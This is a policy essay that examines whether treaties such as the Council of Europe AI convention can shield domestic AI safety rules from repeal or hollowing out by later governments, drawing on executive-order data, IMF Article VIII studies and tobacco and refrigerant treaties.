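# Can International Commitments Protect AI Safety Rules from Later Governments?

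## The problem: rules that the next government can undo

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on artificial intelligence that Joe Biden had signed just under fifteen months earlier, in October 2023. According to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, Biden's order included provisions for developers to share safety information about their models with the government, and it directed federal agencies to study the technology's risks.

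AI safety rules are legal duties meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, such as a duty to test a powerful model before release or to report accidents with it. A later government that dislikes these rules could undo them with a signature or a vote at home. One proposed remedy is to sign an international agreement that requires the same rules, so that a later government would have to break or leave the agreement in full view of other governments to undo them. Political scientists use the term "lock-in" for using an international obligation to hold a domestic policy in place against future governments. Most of the evidence on whether it works comes from human rights, investment, trade, environmental and arms control agreements, because few AI agreements are old enough to have been tested by a later government that opposed them.

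### How a rule comes undone

A government can roll back rules in several ways, some much easier to see than others. Repeal is the most visible. The AI order was one of 78 presidential actions (67 executive orders and 11 memoranda) that Trump cancelled in a single document, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In it, he also told the heads of two White House policy councils to review everything the government had done under the cancelled orders, including the measures agencies had built on them, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

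A government can get much of the same effect more quietly. It can suspend a rule, which lifts the duty for a time but leaves the text unchanged. It can delay a rule that has not yet taken effect. It can weaken a rule, for example by raising the size threshold for mandatory testing until it covers hardly any AI models. It can also stop enforcing a rule.

The least visible method is hollowing out, where the government keeps the rule on the books but removes the people and money that make it work. In *Structural Deregulation*, the legal scholars Freeman and Jacobs (2021) describe how US presidents do this. Presidents leave agencies short of staff and without permanent leaders, sideline experts, move resources elsewhere, load agencies with busywork and damage their reputations. *Administrative Sabotage* gives the example of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. When its director resigned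 in 2017, Trump used a statute on temporary vacancies to put his budget director in charge. The new head weakened the bureau from within, although Congress had not changed its mandate.

Freeman and Jacobs looked for a legal remedy and found very little. The Administrative Procedure Act, the US statute on how agencies make rules, exempts matters of agency management and personnel from its rulemaking requirements, and courts generally treat the president as outside the Act. The Constitution obliges the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed, but it is unclear whether any court could enforce this against a president who lets an agency decline. Presidents can also work around the statutes that protect civil servants and agency budgets. The damage lasts because a later president who wants the old policy back can reissue a text fairly quickly but needs years to rebuild a scattered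 staff. In February 2025, Freeman and Jacobs (2025) argued in *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'* that the new administration was aggressively using these tactics again.

This matters a lot for lock-in. If an agency that must inspect AI developers has only four inspectors left, the inspection law may still be unchanged, so someone who checks only the statute won't see the problem.

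### How easily each kind of domestic rule goes

Executive orders are the easiest rules to undo. A president can amend or revoke a predecessor's order by issuing a new one, as the political scientist Sharece Thrower wrote in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Congress does not have to vote, and opponents rarely have a good way to challenge the change in court. American policy also relies on executive orders more than it used to. States United's *Executive (Dis)Order* puts the pace of Trump's second term at roughly 167 orders a year, the highest rate since Franklin Roosevelt.

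Agency regulations take more work to undo. A US agency has to follow the same steps to repeal a rule as to create one. It gathers data, publishes a notice of its proposal and, with some exceptions, gives the public at least 30 days to comment, as POGO's *Trump Administration Deregulatory Push Risks Corporate Capture* explains. Opponents can then sue. None of this stops a determined government, but it takes time and forces officials to give reasons that a judge may read.

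A government needs the legislature to repeal a statute, and how hard that is varies greatly by country. In the United States, both houses of Congress must pass the repeal and the president must sign it, or two-thirds of each house must override a veto, so a divided Congress makes repealing an old law about as hard as passing a new one. In Britain, a government with a solid majority in the House of Commons can repeal almost any Act, and constitutional doctrine holds that no Parliament can bind the next. Constitutions are the hardest to change. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, which would protect a rule very well but would be unworkable for a testing threshold that may need revision every year.

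Rules that are harder to undo take more political support to adopt. A president without a friendly Congress has to rely on executive orders, despite having the most reason to fear reversal.

Still, weak forms are less fragile in practice than they look on paper. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined the US executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, a statistical method that follows each item from its start and estimates how circumstances change its risk of ending. How long an order lasted depended partly on traits fixed when the president signed it and partly on the political climate it met afterwards. A later manuscript of hers, *Between Two Fires*, supplies the raw frequencies. Of all the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, presidents later altered half: they revoked 31 percent, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent,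 meaning that they suspended the old order's authority, sometimes only for a while. (The shares add up to more than 50 because some orders met more than one of these fates.)

The manuscript also uses data from 1955 to 2013 to test what restrains presidents who want to alter an order. Presidents altered fewer orders when they faced a hostile or a cohesive Congress, and fewer when the public disapproved of them. Both effects were strongest for big changes such as revocation. So domestic politics gives some protection to even the weakest kind of rule. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a formal model to argue that a president's order can start a feedback loop that softens opposition to it, and that the power of the interest groups involved decides whether the policy lasts.

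The 31 percent figure counts revocations by any president at any later date, including routine removal of orders that had finished their work decades earlier. It doesn't measure the chance that a hostile successor will revoke a contested order, which would be the more useful figure for AI. It is also probably out of date. In their first years in office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump, in 2017, revoked eleven of Obama's. In January 2025, Trump revoked 67 of Biden's in one day.

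### What a state takes on when it joins a treaty

A binding obligation is a duty under international law, and the usual way to create one is a treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which is itself a treaty about how treaties work, defines the term as a written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever its title. Two of its articles carry most of the weight. Under Article 26 the parties must perform a treaty in good faith once it is in force. Under Article 27 a party cannot point to its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform. If a treaty requires a country to keep a reporting rule for AI accidents and a new parliament repeals that rule, the vote is no defence against the other parties' complaint. (Whether a judge inside the country would do anything about it is a separate matter, and depends on the country.)

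States usually join a multilateral treaty in stages. Signature normally comes first. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet express the state's consent to the obligations; as the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains, it shows a willingness to continue the process. Signing does immediately oblige the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but a new government can end that duty by announcing that the state does not intend to join. The state gives its consent when it ratifies, and the time between signature and ratification allows it to win approval at home and pass any legislation the treaty needs. Even after ratifying, the state may not yet have obligations under the main provisions, because the treaty must first enter into force, and many treaties do so only after a set number of states have ratified.

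The Council of Europe's convention on AI shows how wide the gaps between signature, ratification and entry into force can be. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in September 2024 as the first binding international treaty on AI. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, the latest being Albania in June 2026, and only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, as Wahl noted in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only toward the total of five. The United States signed on the first day, under Biden, but has not ratified, so its signature gave American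 AI rules almost no protection from the next president.

Governments also make many agreements that they never meant to be binding. Whether an agreement is binding depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties, and its title is poor evidence of that. Negotiators often choose the word "declaration" because they want to state aspirations without legal duties, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992 on environment and development, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty.

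Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, assembled two databases containing more than 3,000 non-binding US agreements, and they argue that such agreements increasingly overshadow treaties. Non-binding agreements are appealing because US law traditionally imposed none of the domestic requirements that apply to binding ones. The executive branch did not collect them centrally or report them systematically to Congress, though recent legislation has closed part of that gap. But they are a weak way to lock in AI safety rules, because a later government can drop a political declaration without breaking any law, even if doing so may embarrass it.

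A company's pledge to a government, even a sincere one, is weaker still for this purpose. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as an agreement between states, and a firm that promises to test its models takes on no duty under international law. More importantly, the pledge doesn't oblige any government to act. If the company later drops it and the new government does nothing, that government has broken no promise.

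### Binding oneself and binding a successor

A commitment device is a way to bind yourself in advance by making a later change of course difficult or impossible. The usual example comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and tells them to pull the ropes tighter if he begs for release. He knows that he will want the wrong thing when he hears the song, so he takes the choice away from himself.

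A government that signs a treaty to protect its AI rules is trying to bind its successor rather than itself. The successor never agreed to the treaty and may have won an election by promising to abandon it. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, Moravcsik (2000) argues that governments turn to international enforcement when it protects the current government's preferences against future domestic alternatives. They give up some freedom of action, known as sovereignty costs, and accept that loss when the reduction in political uncertainty is worth more to them.

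Moravcsik's main case is the European human rights system, where newly established democracies led the push for binding enforcement. They feared the end of democracy itself, and few people object to constraining a would-be dictator. Lock-in is harder to justify for an AI safety rule, because the successor who wants it gone may be an ordinary elected opposition that thinks the rule is expensive and badly drafted, and it may be right. Freeman and Jacobs object to hollowing out partly because democratic norms disfavour entrenching one's policies against later majorities, and the same norm counts against lock-in. Governments can also use lock-in to protect bad policies as well as good ones. Moravcsik notes that autocracies used the same logic to stabilise one another under the Concert of Europe in the nineteenth century. A government hostile to AI regulation could sign a treaty that forbids it.

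### What would count as success

Lock-in succeeds when a later government wants a rollback and has the domestic power to carry it out, but the commitment prevents it. It partly succeeds when the commitment delays the rollback or makes it less extensive than the government wanted.

The survival of a rule is far from enough to meet that test. Suppose a government signs a treaty that requires AI developers to report serious accidents, then loses the next election, and the reporting rule is still there ten years later. The successor may have liked the rule, lacked the votes to repeal it, or had more urgent things to do. The rule may also have survived only on paper, with nobody left to read the accident reports. Thrower's figures show that presidents never revoked about 69 percent of the executive orders issued between 1949 and 2013, so even the least durable kind of rule is more likely than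 not to survive. Sometimes a policy survives even when a leader openly wants to end it. On taking office in 2009, Obama ordered the prison at Guantánamo Bay closed within a year, but it was still open when he left eight years later. Domestic resistance and the difficulty of moving the prisoners kept it open, not a treaty obligation.

Selection is also a problem, because governments tend to join agreements that require what their countries already want to do. The popularity that got the treaty ratified then keeps the rule in place, so the treaty looks effective even though the rule would have survived without it. A comparison of countries that joined with countries that didn't will mix this selection effect with any real effect of the treaty, unless the researcher finds a way to separate them.

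Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a treaty that did prevent repeal. They are least likely to see the clearest successes, because a minister who drops the idea after being advised that repeal would breach a treaty may leave no public record. The most useful cases are therefore those in which a government had the votes to repeal but held back, and in which a manifesto promise, draft bill, cabinet paper or similar evidence shows that it wanted to repeal.

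## When a commitment changes a later government's choice

A government can have reason to limit its own future choices even if it expects to win every future election. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that policymakers who pick the best policy at each moment can end up with worse results than those who must follow a rule.

One of their examples is a flood plain, where the best outcome is that nobody builds. Once people have built there, though, the government's best option is to protect them with costly dams and levees. People expect this, so they build. A promise never to build levees won't stop them, because they know the government will change its mind once the houses are standing. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that looks best in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, even though nobody's goals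 have changed.

The algebra for two periods is short. Let x₁ and x₂ be what people do in periods 1 and 2, let π₂ be the government's policy in period 2, and let S be a measure of social welfare that everyone accepts. A government that waits until period 2 to decide takes x₁ as given, and chooses π₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could commit itself in period 1 would add another term to the left-hand side:

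(∂x₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This term captures how people's expectations of the later policy change what they do beforehand. The two governments choose the same policy only if the term is zero, which means that people ignore the future or their early decisions don't affect welfare. Kydland and Prescott attribute the problem to the lack of a mechanism that makes a later policymaker consider how expectations of its policy shaped decisions people have already made.

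The same applies to an AI testing law. Developers will put off hiring evaluators and building test facilities if they expect the law to be repealed. By the time a new government reviews the law, developers have already made or skipped these investments, so the government has little reason to consider how expectations about its decision affected them.

But Kydland and Prescott assume that the government's goal stays the same throughout, so the later government can agree that everyone is better off if its choices are restricted. When an election brings in a party that dislikes AI regulation, the goal changes, and the commitment becomes a way for one party to restrict another.

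The philosopher Jon Elster came to have a similar doubt. His *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made Ulysses tied to the mast a standard image of commitment, which many scholars applied to constitutions. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that societies don't bind themselves as individuals do. He cited the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that people in politics try only to bind others. Elster also pointed out that a society usually has nothing outside itself to hold it, unlike Ulysses, who had a mast and a crew. He allowed a partial exception for international institutions with enforcement powers, which can make it harder, but not impossible, to go back on a commitment.

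*Strategic Globalization* (2011) adopts Seip's view of treaties and argues that political parties often embrace international legal commitments to overcome domestic obstacles to their policy and electoral goals.

### When binding a successor is worth the price

Moravcsik's theory starts from this partisan picture. He argues that governments accept sovereignty costs when reducing political uncertainty matters more to them. These costs include the risk that international judges will strike down policies the government likes. He expects them to be higher than the costs of giving power to a domestic court, because a common international standard will fit each country's laws and habits less well.

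He argues in words, but the condition is easy to write down. Let p be the probability that a hostile government takes over, L the loss to the present government if its policy is then undone, and e the amount by which the commitment lowers the chance of that undoing. The present government should join if p × e × L is greater than the sovereignty cost. A government whose opponents like its policy has a p close to zero, so it has little to gain. The keenest supporters should be governments that care a lot about a policy and face strong opponents of it. (Moravcsik found this pattern in the founding of the European human rights system, but Simmons, in *Why Commit?*, found little sign of it in global data on the main UN treaty on civil and political rights.)

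Moravcsik thinks the same logic could apply well beyond human rights when a government is unsure about future politics at home, a consensus of foreign governments supports its position, and cooperation gives domestic groups a reason to back the current policy. His example is Mexico's entry into the North American Free Trade Agreement. Mexico won relatively few economic concessions from the United States and Canada, so many analysts see the agreement mainly as a way to make its market reforms credible. The two partners were closer in their views to the reforming government than to Mexican protectionists, and Mexicans expected that breaking away alone would be expensive.

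The condition about foreign governments could be a serious obstacle for AI. If the countries that matter most want looser rules than the government trying to protect its own, they will agree only to a looser treaty, and no treaty will protect the stricter domestic rule.

The argument so far takes e for granted. A government gains nothing from a treaty that wouldn't change what its successor does, however much it fears that successor.

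### The successor's three routes

Suppose a new government wants to get rid of an AI testing rule that a treaty requires. It could breach the treaty openly by repealing the rule while remaining a party. It could withdraw lawfully by announcing its exit, waiting out the notice period and then repealing the rule. Or it could stay in the treaty and keep the rule in law but make it ineffective.

In a simple model, the government chooses the route with the largest net gain. The rule survives intact only if the net gains from all three routes are negative.

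Open breach brings the full benefit immediately, but other states or a court may penalize the government, so the expected penalty is its size multiplied by the chance that it is imposed. Withdrawal brings no benefit until the notice period ends. Hollowing out the rule brings only part of the benefit, because the rule still burdens companies somewhat, but the government risks little because critics have no repealed law to point to.

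The following numbers are illustrative. The new government gains 3 units of political value for each year without the rule and expects to serve one four-year term. Breach carries a 40 percent chance of a 15-unit penalty. Withdrawal loses the government 4 units of goodwill and other membership benefits. Hollowing out keeps 70 percent of the gain, minus 1 unit.

| Route | Gain over four years | Expected cost | Net gain |
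|---|---|---|---|
| Open breach | 3 × 4 = 12 | 0.4 × 15 = 6 | 6 |
| Withdrawal with one year's notice | 3 × 3 = 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Withdrawal with three years' notice | 3 × 1 = 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Hollowing out | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 | 1 | 7.4 |

With one year's notice, withdrawing from the treaty, breaching it and hollowing out the rule are all worthwhile for the government, and it chooses to hollow out the rule. Three years' notice would make withdrawal no longer worthwhile, but the government would still hollow out the rule, so the longer notice period would achieve nothing. It could matter in a treaty that had already made both breach and hollowing out unattractive.

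Making a government's preferred route more costly can also lead it to choose the next most attractive one. Suppose that foreign inspectors under the treaty raise the cost of hollowing out from 1 to 5. The net gain from hollowing out falls to 3.4, so the government now prefers open breach, which has a net gain of 6. Deterring breach as well would require a penalty above 30 at the same 40 percent chance of paying, or a chance above 80 percent at the same penalty.

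The treaty in the example is still a partial success. Without it, and ignoring domestic obstacles, the new government could repeal the rule and gain the full 12. With the treaty, the government settles for 70 percent of that gain, and part of the rule still works. However, the damage to the agency is slow to repair and may cause less public anger than an open repeal would have.

A treaty protects a rule better against successors that only mildly oppose it. Under the same assumptions, with one year's notice for withdrawal, a successor would breach the treaty only if it gained more than 1.5 a year from losing the rule, and would withdraw only if it gained more than about 1.3. But a successor that gained between about 0.36 and 1.3 would stay in the treaty and weaken the rule in practice.

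How well a notice period deters withdrawal depends on how long politicians expect to stay in power. A government confident of two full terms would have five years to benefit after a three-year wait, so its net gain from withdrawal would be 11 instead of −1. It could also announce its withdrawal and weaken the agency while it waits.

The model leaves out uncertainty, though governments rarely know these costs in advance. It also leaves out that a leader who campaigned against a treaty may gain votes by leaving it, which turns a cost into a benefit, and that the new government can ask its partners for easier terms. In the formal model of *Re-election and Renegotiation* (2018), the agreement made before an election becomes the starting point for whatever the next government renegotiates. If that is right, a strict treaty might help even when the next government rejects it, because bargaining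 would start from the strict text. The prospect of an election can also make the original negotiations fail.

Real governments look for such compromises. *International Commitments and Democracy* (2009) examines how the elections of John F. Kennedy in the United States and Willy Brandt in West Germany affected their countries' alliance commitments. It concludes that nobody can settle in principle whether the treaty or the new majority deserves more respect. It also finds that constitutional democracies manage the conflict through practices such as consultation and public diplomacy.

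### The availability problem

A treaty is most useful to a government when the opposition strongly dislikes the rule, but it is also hardest to get then.

An American president needs two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, which almost always requires votes from the other party. That party can block a treaty if it dislikes the rule, so a treaty is most likely to pass when the other party supports the rule and would be unlikely to repeal it even without a treaty.

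A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a treaty halves the risk of repeal in countries that ratify it. Among 100 countries where the opposition supports the rule, 90 ratify, but only 5 percent of those would have repealed the rule without the treaty, so the treaty prevents about two repeals. Among 100 countries where the opposition is hostile to the rule, 60 percent would repeal it without the treaty, but only 10 countries ratify, so the treaty prevents three repeals. Although the treaty works rather well where governments join it, it prevents very few repeals in either group.

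Ratification also requires more than support for the policy. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, point out that the coalition behind a treaty has to include people who want to bind the government. A legislator may vote for AI testing this year but object to promising it to foreign governments for decades.

A president can sometimes win the missing votes by making concessions. *Ratification Premium* compares two pairs of arms control treaties, each pair with one treaty under a Republican president and one under a Democrat. The Republicans secured ratification easily, but the Democrats had to offer large concessions. Barack Obama got the New START treaty with Russia through the Senate by agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear weapons. Jimmy Carter came close to a similar bargain over the SALT II treaty, in exchange for higher defence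 spending, before a series of crises made Americans more worried about the Soviet Union. A government that wants to protect an AI rule might have to make similar concessions, perhaps by giving up other parts of its AI policy. It would then have to consider whether the protected rule is worth more than what it gave up.

The problem is milder where a simple majority can ratify a treaty. Moravcsik notes that governments generally ratify treaties this way, whereas changing constitutional rules usually takes a supermajority. But if a government can join a treaty without the opposition's support, a later government may also be able to leave without such support.

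Lock-in probably works best when the opposition accepts the rule at ratification and turns against it years later. This could well happen with AI, because many parties have had little time to settle on a position. A government that wants such a treaty should therefore seek it while the subject is still fairly uncontroversial, even though the treaty will look unnecessary then.

### Do treaties constrain governments or select them?

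The availability problem also makes the evidence hard to interpret because it adds to the selection effect, in which the governments that manage to join are mostly those that would have complied anyway.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states consider whether they will be able to comply with a treaty before they sign it. They were responding to scholars who had found that states generally keep their treaties and that enforcement is rarely a problem. They judged an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and they suspected that many agreements with excellent compliance were shallow. For example, if every large AI developer already publishes a safety policy, a treaty that requires them to publish one will have perfect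 compliance but no depth, because it won't change what they do.

Researchers have debated the issue most thoroughly in studies of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A country that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments to foreigners for ordinary current transactions such as imports. Governments short of foreign currency are often tempted to break this promise. The article suits a test of legal commitment because acceptance is voluntary, the IMF doesn't directly reward countries for accepting or punish them for refusing, and a country can't formally withdraw its acceptance.

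Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries bound by Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than comparable countries that were not. She attributed this to reputation, arguing that a government loses credibility with markets if it breaks a legal promise.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reexamined the same data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. In the raw data, countries that had signed Article VIII had restrictions in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (about 26 percent), compared with 1,326 of 1,746 (about 76 percent) for non-signatories. But much of the change came before countries signed. Among those that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent over roughly the last four years before signature. This is partly because IMF officials usually urged a country to remove its restrictions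 first and pressed it to sign afterwards.

Von Stein compared the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. She worried most about differences that researchers can't observe, such as a government's commitment to open markets. To deal with them, she jointly estimated three equations for whether a country signs, whether a signatory restricts payments, and whether a non-signatory does. She allowed the unexplained part of the signing decision to be correlated with the unexplained part of later behaviour.

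For signatories that correlation was −0.53, so the hidden factors that led countries to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. After this correction, signing lowered the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screens countries, because the effort of qualifying keeps out those that would not comply. She added that the legal commitment seems to have little power to constrain a state once the conditions that led it to sign have changed. The arrival of a hostile government would be such a change, which weakens the case for using commitments to lock in rules.

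Simmons and Hopkins disputed both the theory and the statistics. They argued that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Normally, only governments that mean to comply will accept the political burden of joining, but once they join, they will try harder to comply in difficult times. A government might also remove its restrictions early because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty deserves some credit for the improvement before signature.

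Their statistical objections were quite damaging. Von Stein's signing equation included a marker for the years after signature, which identifies signatories perfectly, so the standard estimation method can't produce valid results. They also showed that the correction for selection accounted for only a small part of the gap between her result and the original one. Without the correction, and with the rest of her model unchanged, the estimated effect for countries with a restriction in the past year was 13.7 percentage points, compared with 9.8 with it. Most of the remaining gap came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction.

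For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins used matching, which pairs each case with a similar one that lacks the factor under study. For 66 countries, each observed over the six years around its first acceptance of Article VIII, they looked for matches among 1,634 six-year periods in which a country had not signed. They matched on past restrictions and the estimated likelihood of signing, and also used signs of political will, such as openness to capital flows and membership of the world trade system. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 countries. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

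That interval is very wide, and Simmons and Hopkins accept that matching can't remove unmeasured differences. Their window also ends one year after signature, when in many countries the government that signed would still have been in office, so the result is weaker evidence about lock-in.

A later reanalysis partly supported both sides. In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) modelled signature and compliance together, as von Stein had, but dropped the rigid assumptions about how the hidden factors behave. They estimated that Article VIII lowered the probability of restrictions by 5.9 percentage points among countries that signed, and would have lowered it by 10.5 points among those that didn't. Non-signatories would thus have had to change their behaviour more, as one would expect if the treaty screens its members. The effect on signatories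 was smaller than Simmons's original estimate but lasted longer, staying between 5 and 10 points for a decade after signature.

A decade is usually long enough for at least one change of government, so this result is more encouraging for lock-in than von Stein's. But it averages over all later governments, including those that supported the policy.

*When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren, 2009) comes closest to testing a successor with different views. It uses matching to estimate how compliance with Article VIII changes when control of a country's executive shifts from right to left. Such shifts weakened the article's constraining effect, but a significant effect remained. A move to the left is only a rough sign that a government wants to restore currency restrictions, so some of these successors may not have opposed the commitment. Even so, the result suggests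 that a treaty can still constrain governments after the politics that produced it change.

Article VIII is also a favourable case for constraining later governments. It offers no formal way to withdraw, and a government can hardly stop complying in secret, because foreign sellers notice when their payments don't arrive. A successor who dislikes it would mostly have to breach it openly. An AI treaty would probably constrain a hostile successor less if it had an ordinary exit clause and testing duties that an understaffed agency could quietly neglect.

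## What the obligation requires: existing AI agreements and their gaps

The IMF's Article VIII forbids the payment restrictions that a government short of foreign currency wants to impose. Few treaties match a domestic rule so closely. A treaty protects a rule from repeal only as far as it requires that rule, which is called its coverage. A treaty can therefore address the right subject and still provide no coverage.

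New Zealand, for example, passed and then repealed tobacco controls while belonging to the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. In December 2022 its parliament, with a Labour majority, passed a law that would have permanently banned the sale of smoked tobacco to anyone born in 2009 or later, cut the number of shops selling tobacco from about 6,000 to 600, and removed most of the nicotine from cigarettes. The National Party and its partners promised repeal in their coalition agreements of November 2023. Parliament repealed all three measures in February 2024, before any had taken effect.

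The repeal did not breach the convention, because the convention does not require a generational ban. Article 16 obliges parties to prohibit sales to people below an age set in domestic law, or below eighteen, and New Zealand kept its limit of eighteen. Article 2 encourages parties to go further than the convention requires, but a government that does so is free to return to the minimum later. Opponents of the repeal could point to Article 5.3, which obliges governments to protect tobacco policy from the industry's commercial interests. But that article governs how a state makes its policy, and a breach of it would not restore the ban.

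The government would have found it much harder to abolish health warnings. Article 11 requires them to cover at least 30 percent of the main faces of a packet, so a country that abolished them would clearly be in breach, and anyone could prove it by measuring a packet.

We can't tell from this case whether New Zealand would have kept the ban if the convention had required it, because its government never had to choose between its policy and the treaty.

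### How the wording decides what can go

Suppose a country has a statute that requires AI developers to test large models before release, and a new government wants to repeal it. The treaty's wording determines what the government may lawfully do.

If the treaty states only a principle, such as that AI should be safe and trustworthy, the government can repeal the statute and all similar laws. Ministers can argue, perhaps sincerely, that they share the principle but think the statute serves it badly.

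A duty to take "appropriate measures" against AI risks is a little stronger. The government must have some measures in place, but it can repeal the testing statute and publish guidance instead. Any state that objects then has to show that the guidance is not appropriate, a judgement on which experts will disagree.

A duty to reach a result lets each party choose how to reach it. A later government may therefore repeal the statute if it can get the same result another way. The protection depends on how precisely the treaty defines the result. A measured quantity can constrain a government much more than a phrase such as "acceptably safe models," which would rule out very little.

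Negotiators can also write the rule itself into the treaty, as they did with tobacco warnings, so that repealing the rule breaches the treaty. This gives the best coverage, but countries find it hard to agree on such terms, and an AI treaty would lock in the details of a test that might be obsolete within a year.

The Kigali Amendment, agreed in 2016, requires countries to achieve a numerical result. It added hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. The amendment limits each country's production and consumption of these gases, counting each gas in proportion to its warming effect. Starting in 2024, the limit for the United States and most other developed countries is 60 percent of a historical baseline. It drops to 30 percent in 2029 and 15 percent in 2036. The US Senate approved the amendment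 in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, and the United States ratified it the next month.

A 2020 US statute caps the national total in the same steps. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added a regulation that limits which gases companies may use in particular products. After Trump returned to office, the agency set out to loosen these product limits. In autumn 2025, it proposed to let new supermarket refrigeration systems use gases with up to 1,400 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide until 2032. The 2023 regulation set a limit of 150 or 300 times, depending on the system, starting in 2027. The agency also proposed to lift a deadline for installing home air conditioners with parts made before 2025.

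None of this would breach the Kigali Amendment, which has no rules about supermarkets or air conditioners. But the government can't let the country as a whole use more gas than the amendment's ceiling allows without breaching the treaty or leaving it. A tonne of gas rated at 1,400 counts about as much toward the ceiling as nine tonnes rated at 150, so a supermarket that takes advantage of the looser rules leaves less for everyone else. The ceiling halves in 2029 regardless.

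The amendment may have done little to preserve the ceiling. Congress passed the statute and Trump signed it almost two years before ratification. The EPA can't change the statutory ceiling on its own, and large American manufacturers supported both the statute and the treaty. The case is better evidence of what a numerical duty covers than of whether it can constrain an unwilling government.

AI safety has no accepted unit of measurement comparable to a tonne of refrigerant. The closest equivalent is the computing power used to train a model, which some proposed treaties would cap but no existing treaty does.

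### The Council of Europe convention, clause by clause

The Council of Europe's convention, the only binding international treaty devoted to AI rules, relies mostly on "appropriate measures". Article 1(2) obliges each party to "adopt or maintain" appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures to give effect to the convention's provisions, and nine later articles use the same two verbs.

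According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters used "maintain" so that countries with suitable laws could rely on those instead of passing new ones. They did not mean it as a promise not to weaken existing rules, although it can sound like one. Under the report, measures can include guidance, circulars, industry self-regulation agreements and other measures with no legal force. A party may also simplify the rules it already has. A new government could therefore repeal a testing statute, endorse an industry code in its place and make a reasonable case that it still complies.

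The explanatory report states in its opening lines that it is not an authoritative interpretation, so another party could argue for a stricter reading, though that reading would contradict the drafters' own commentary.

The convention was deliberately left loose, and *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) traces this looseness through the published drafts. In 2020 an expert committee compared two options, an ordinary convention with concrete duties and individual rights and a framework convention that sets out broad principles and leaves states wide discretion. The committee saw advantages in the framework because detailed duties might be premature, more states would be willing to join, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Even so, the first draft, from June 2022, covered AI activities by both public bodies and private companies and gave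 people specific rights, such as access to records and human review of decisions. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct regulation of companies and nearly all of these rights. The states negotiated in confidence, so it is hard to establish which of them wanted the changes.

**Private companies.** The most important gap for AI safety is in Article 3, since companies build nearly all of the most capable models. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, it must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. According to the Council of Europe's commentary, voluntary measures can be enough.

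The Dutch Treaty Database reproduces three of these declarations. Norway committed to applying the convention's obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did not specify any. The EU will apply the obligations to companies through its AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets duties for AI developers and users according to risk.

The EU's declaration ties a named domestic law to an international obligation, which seems to bring it closer to lock-in than anything else an AI treaty has produced. But Article 3 lets parties amend their declarations at any time. A future EU majority that wanted to repeal the AI Act could file a new declaration naming other measures, without a notice period or the other parties' consent. The convention also does not require any particular article of the Act or set a date for applying it, and the EU has delayed parts of the Act. The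 declaration would mainly prevent the EU from abolishing the Act without replacing it.

A government that switched from Norway's option to Ukraine's might not gain much, because Stoyanova finds the two hard to tell apart in practice. Both require a party to address the risks from private AI but give it wide discretion over how.

Article 16, on risk management, comes closest to an AI safety law. It requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include monitoring and documentation, and must require testing, "where appropriate", before a system's first use and after significant changes. No clause mentions dangers such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. A party could read the article to cover them, since such a model plainly threatens the right to life, but a government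 that preferred a narrow reading could exclude them.

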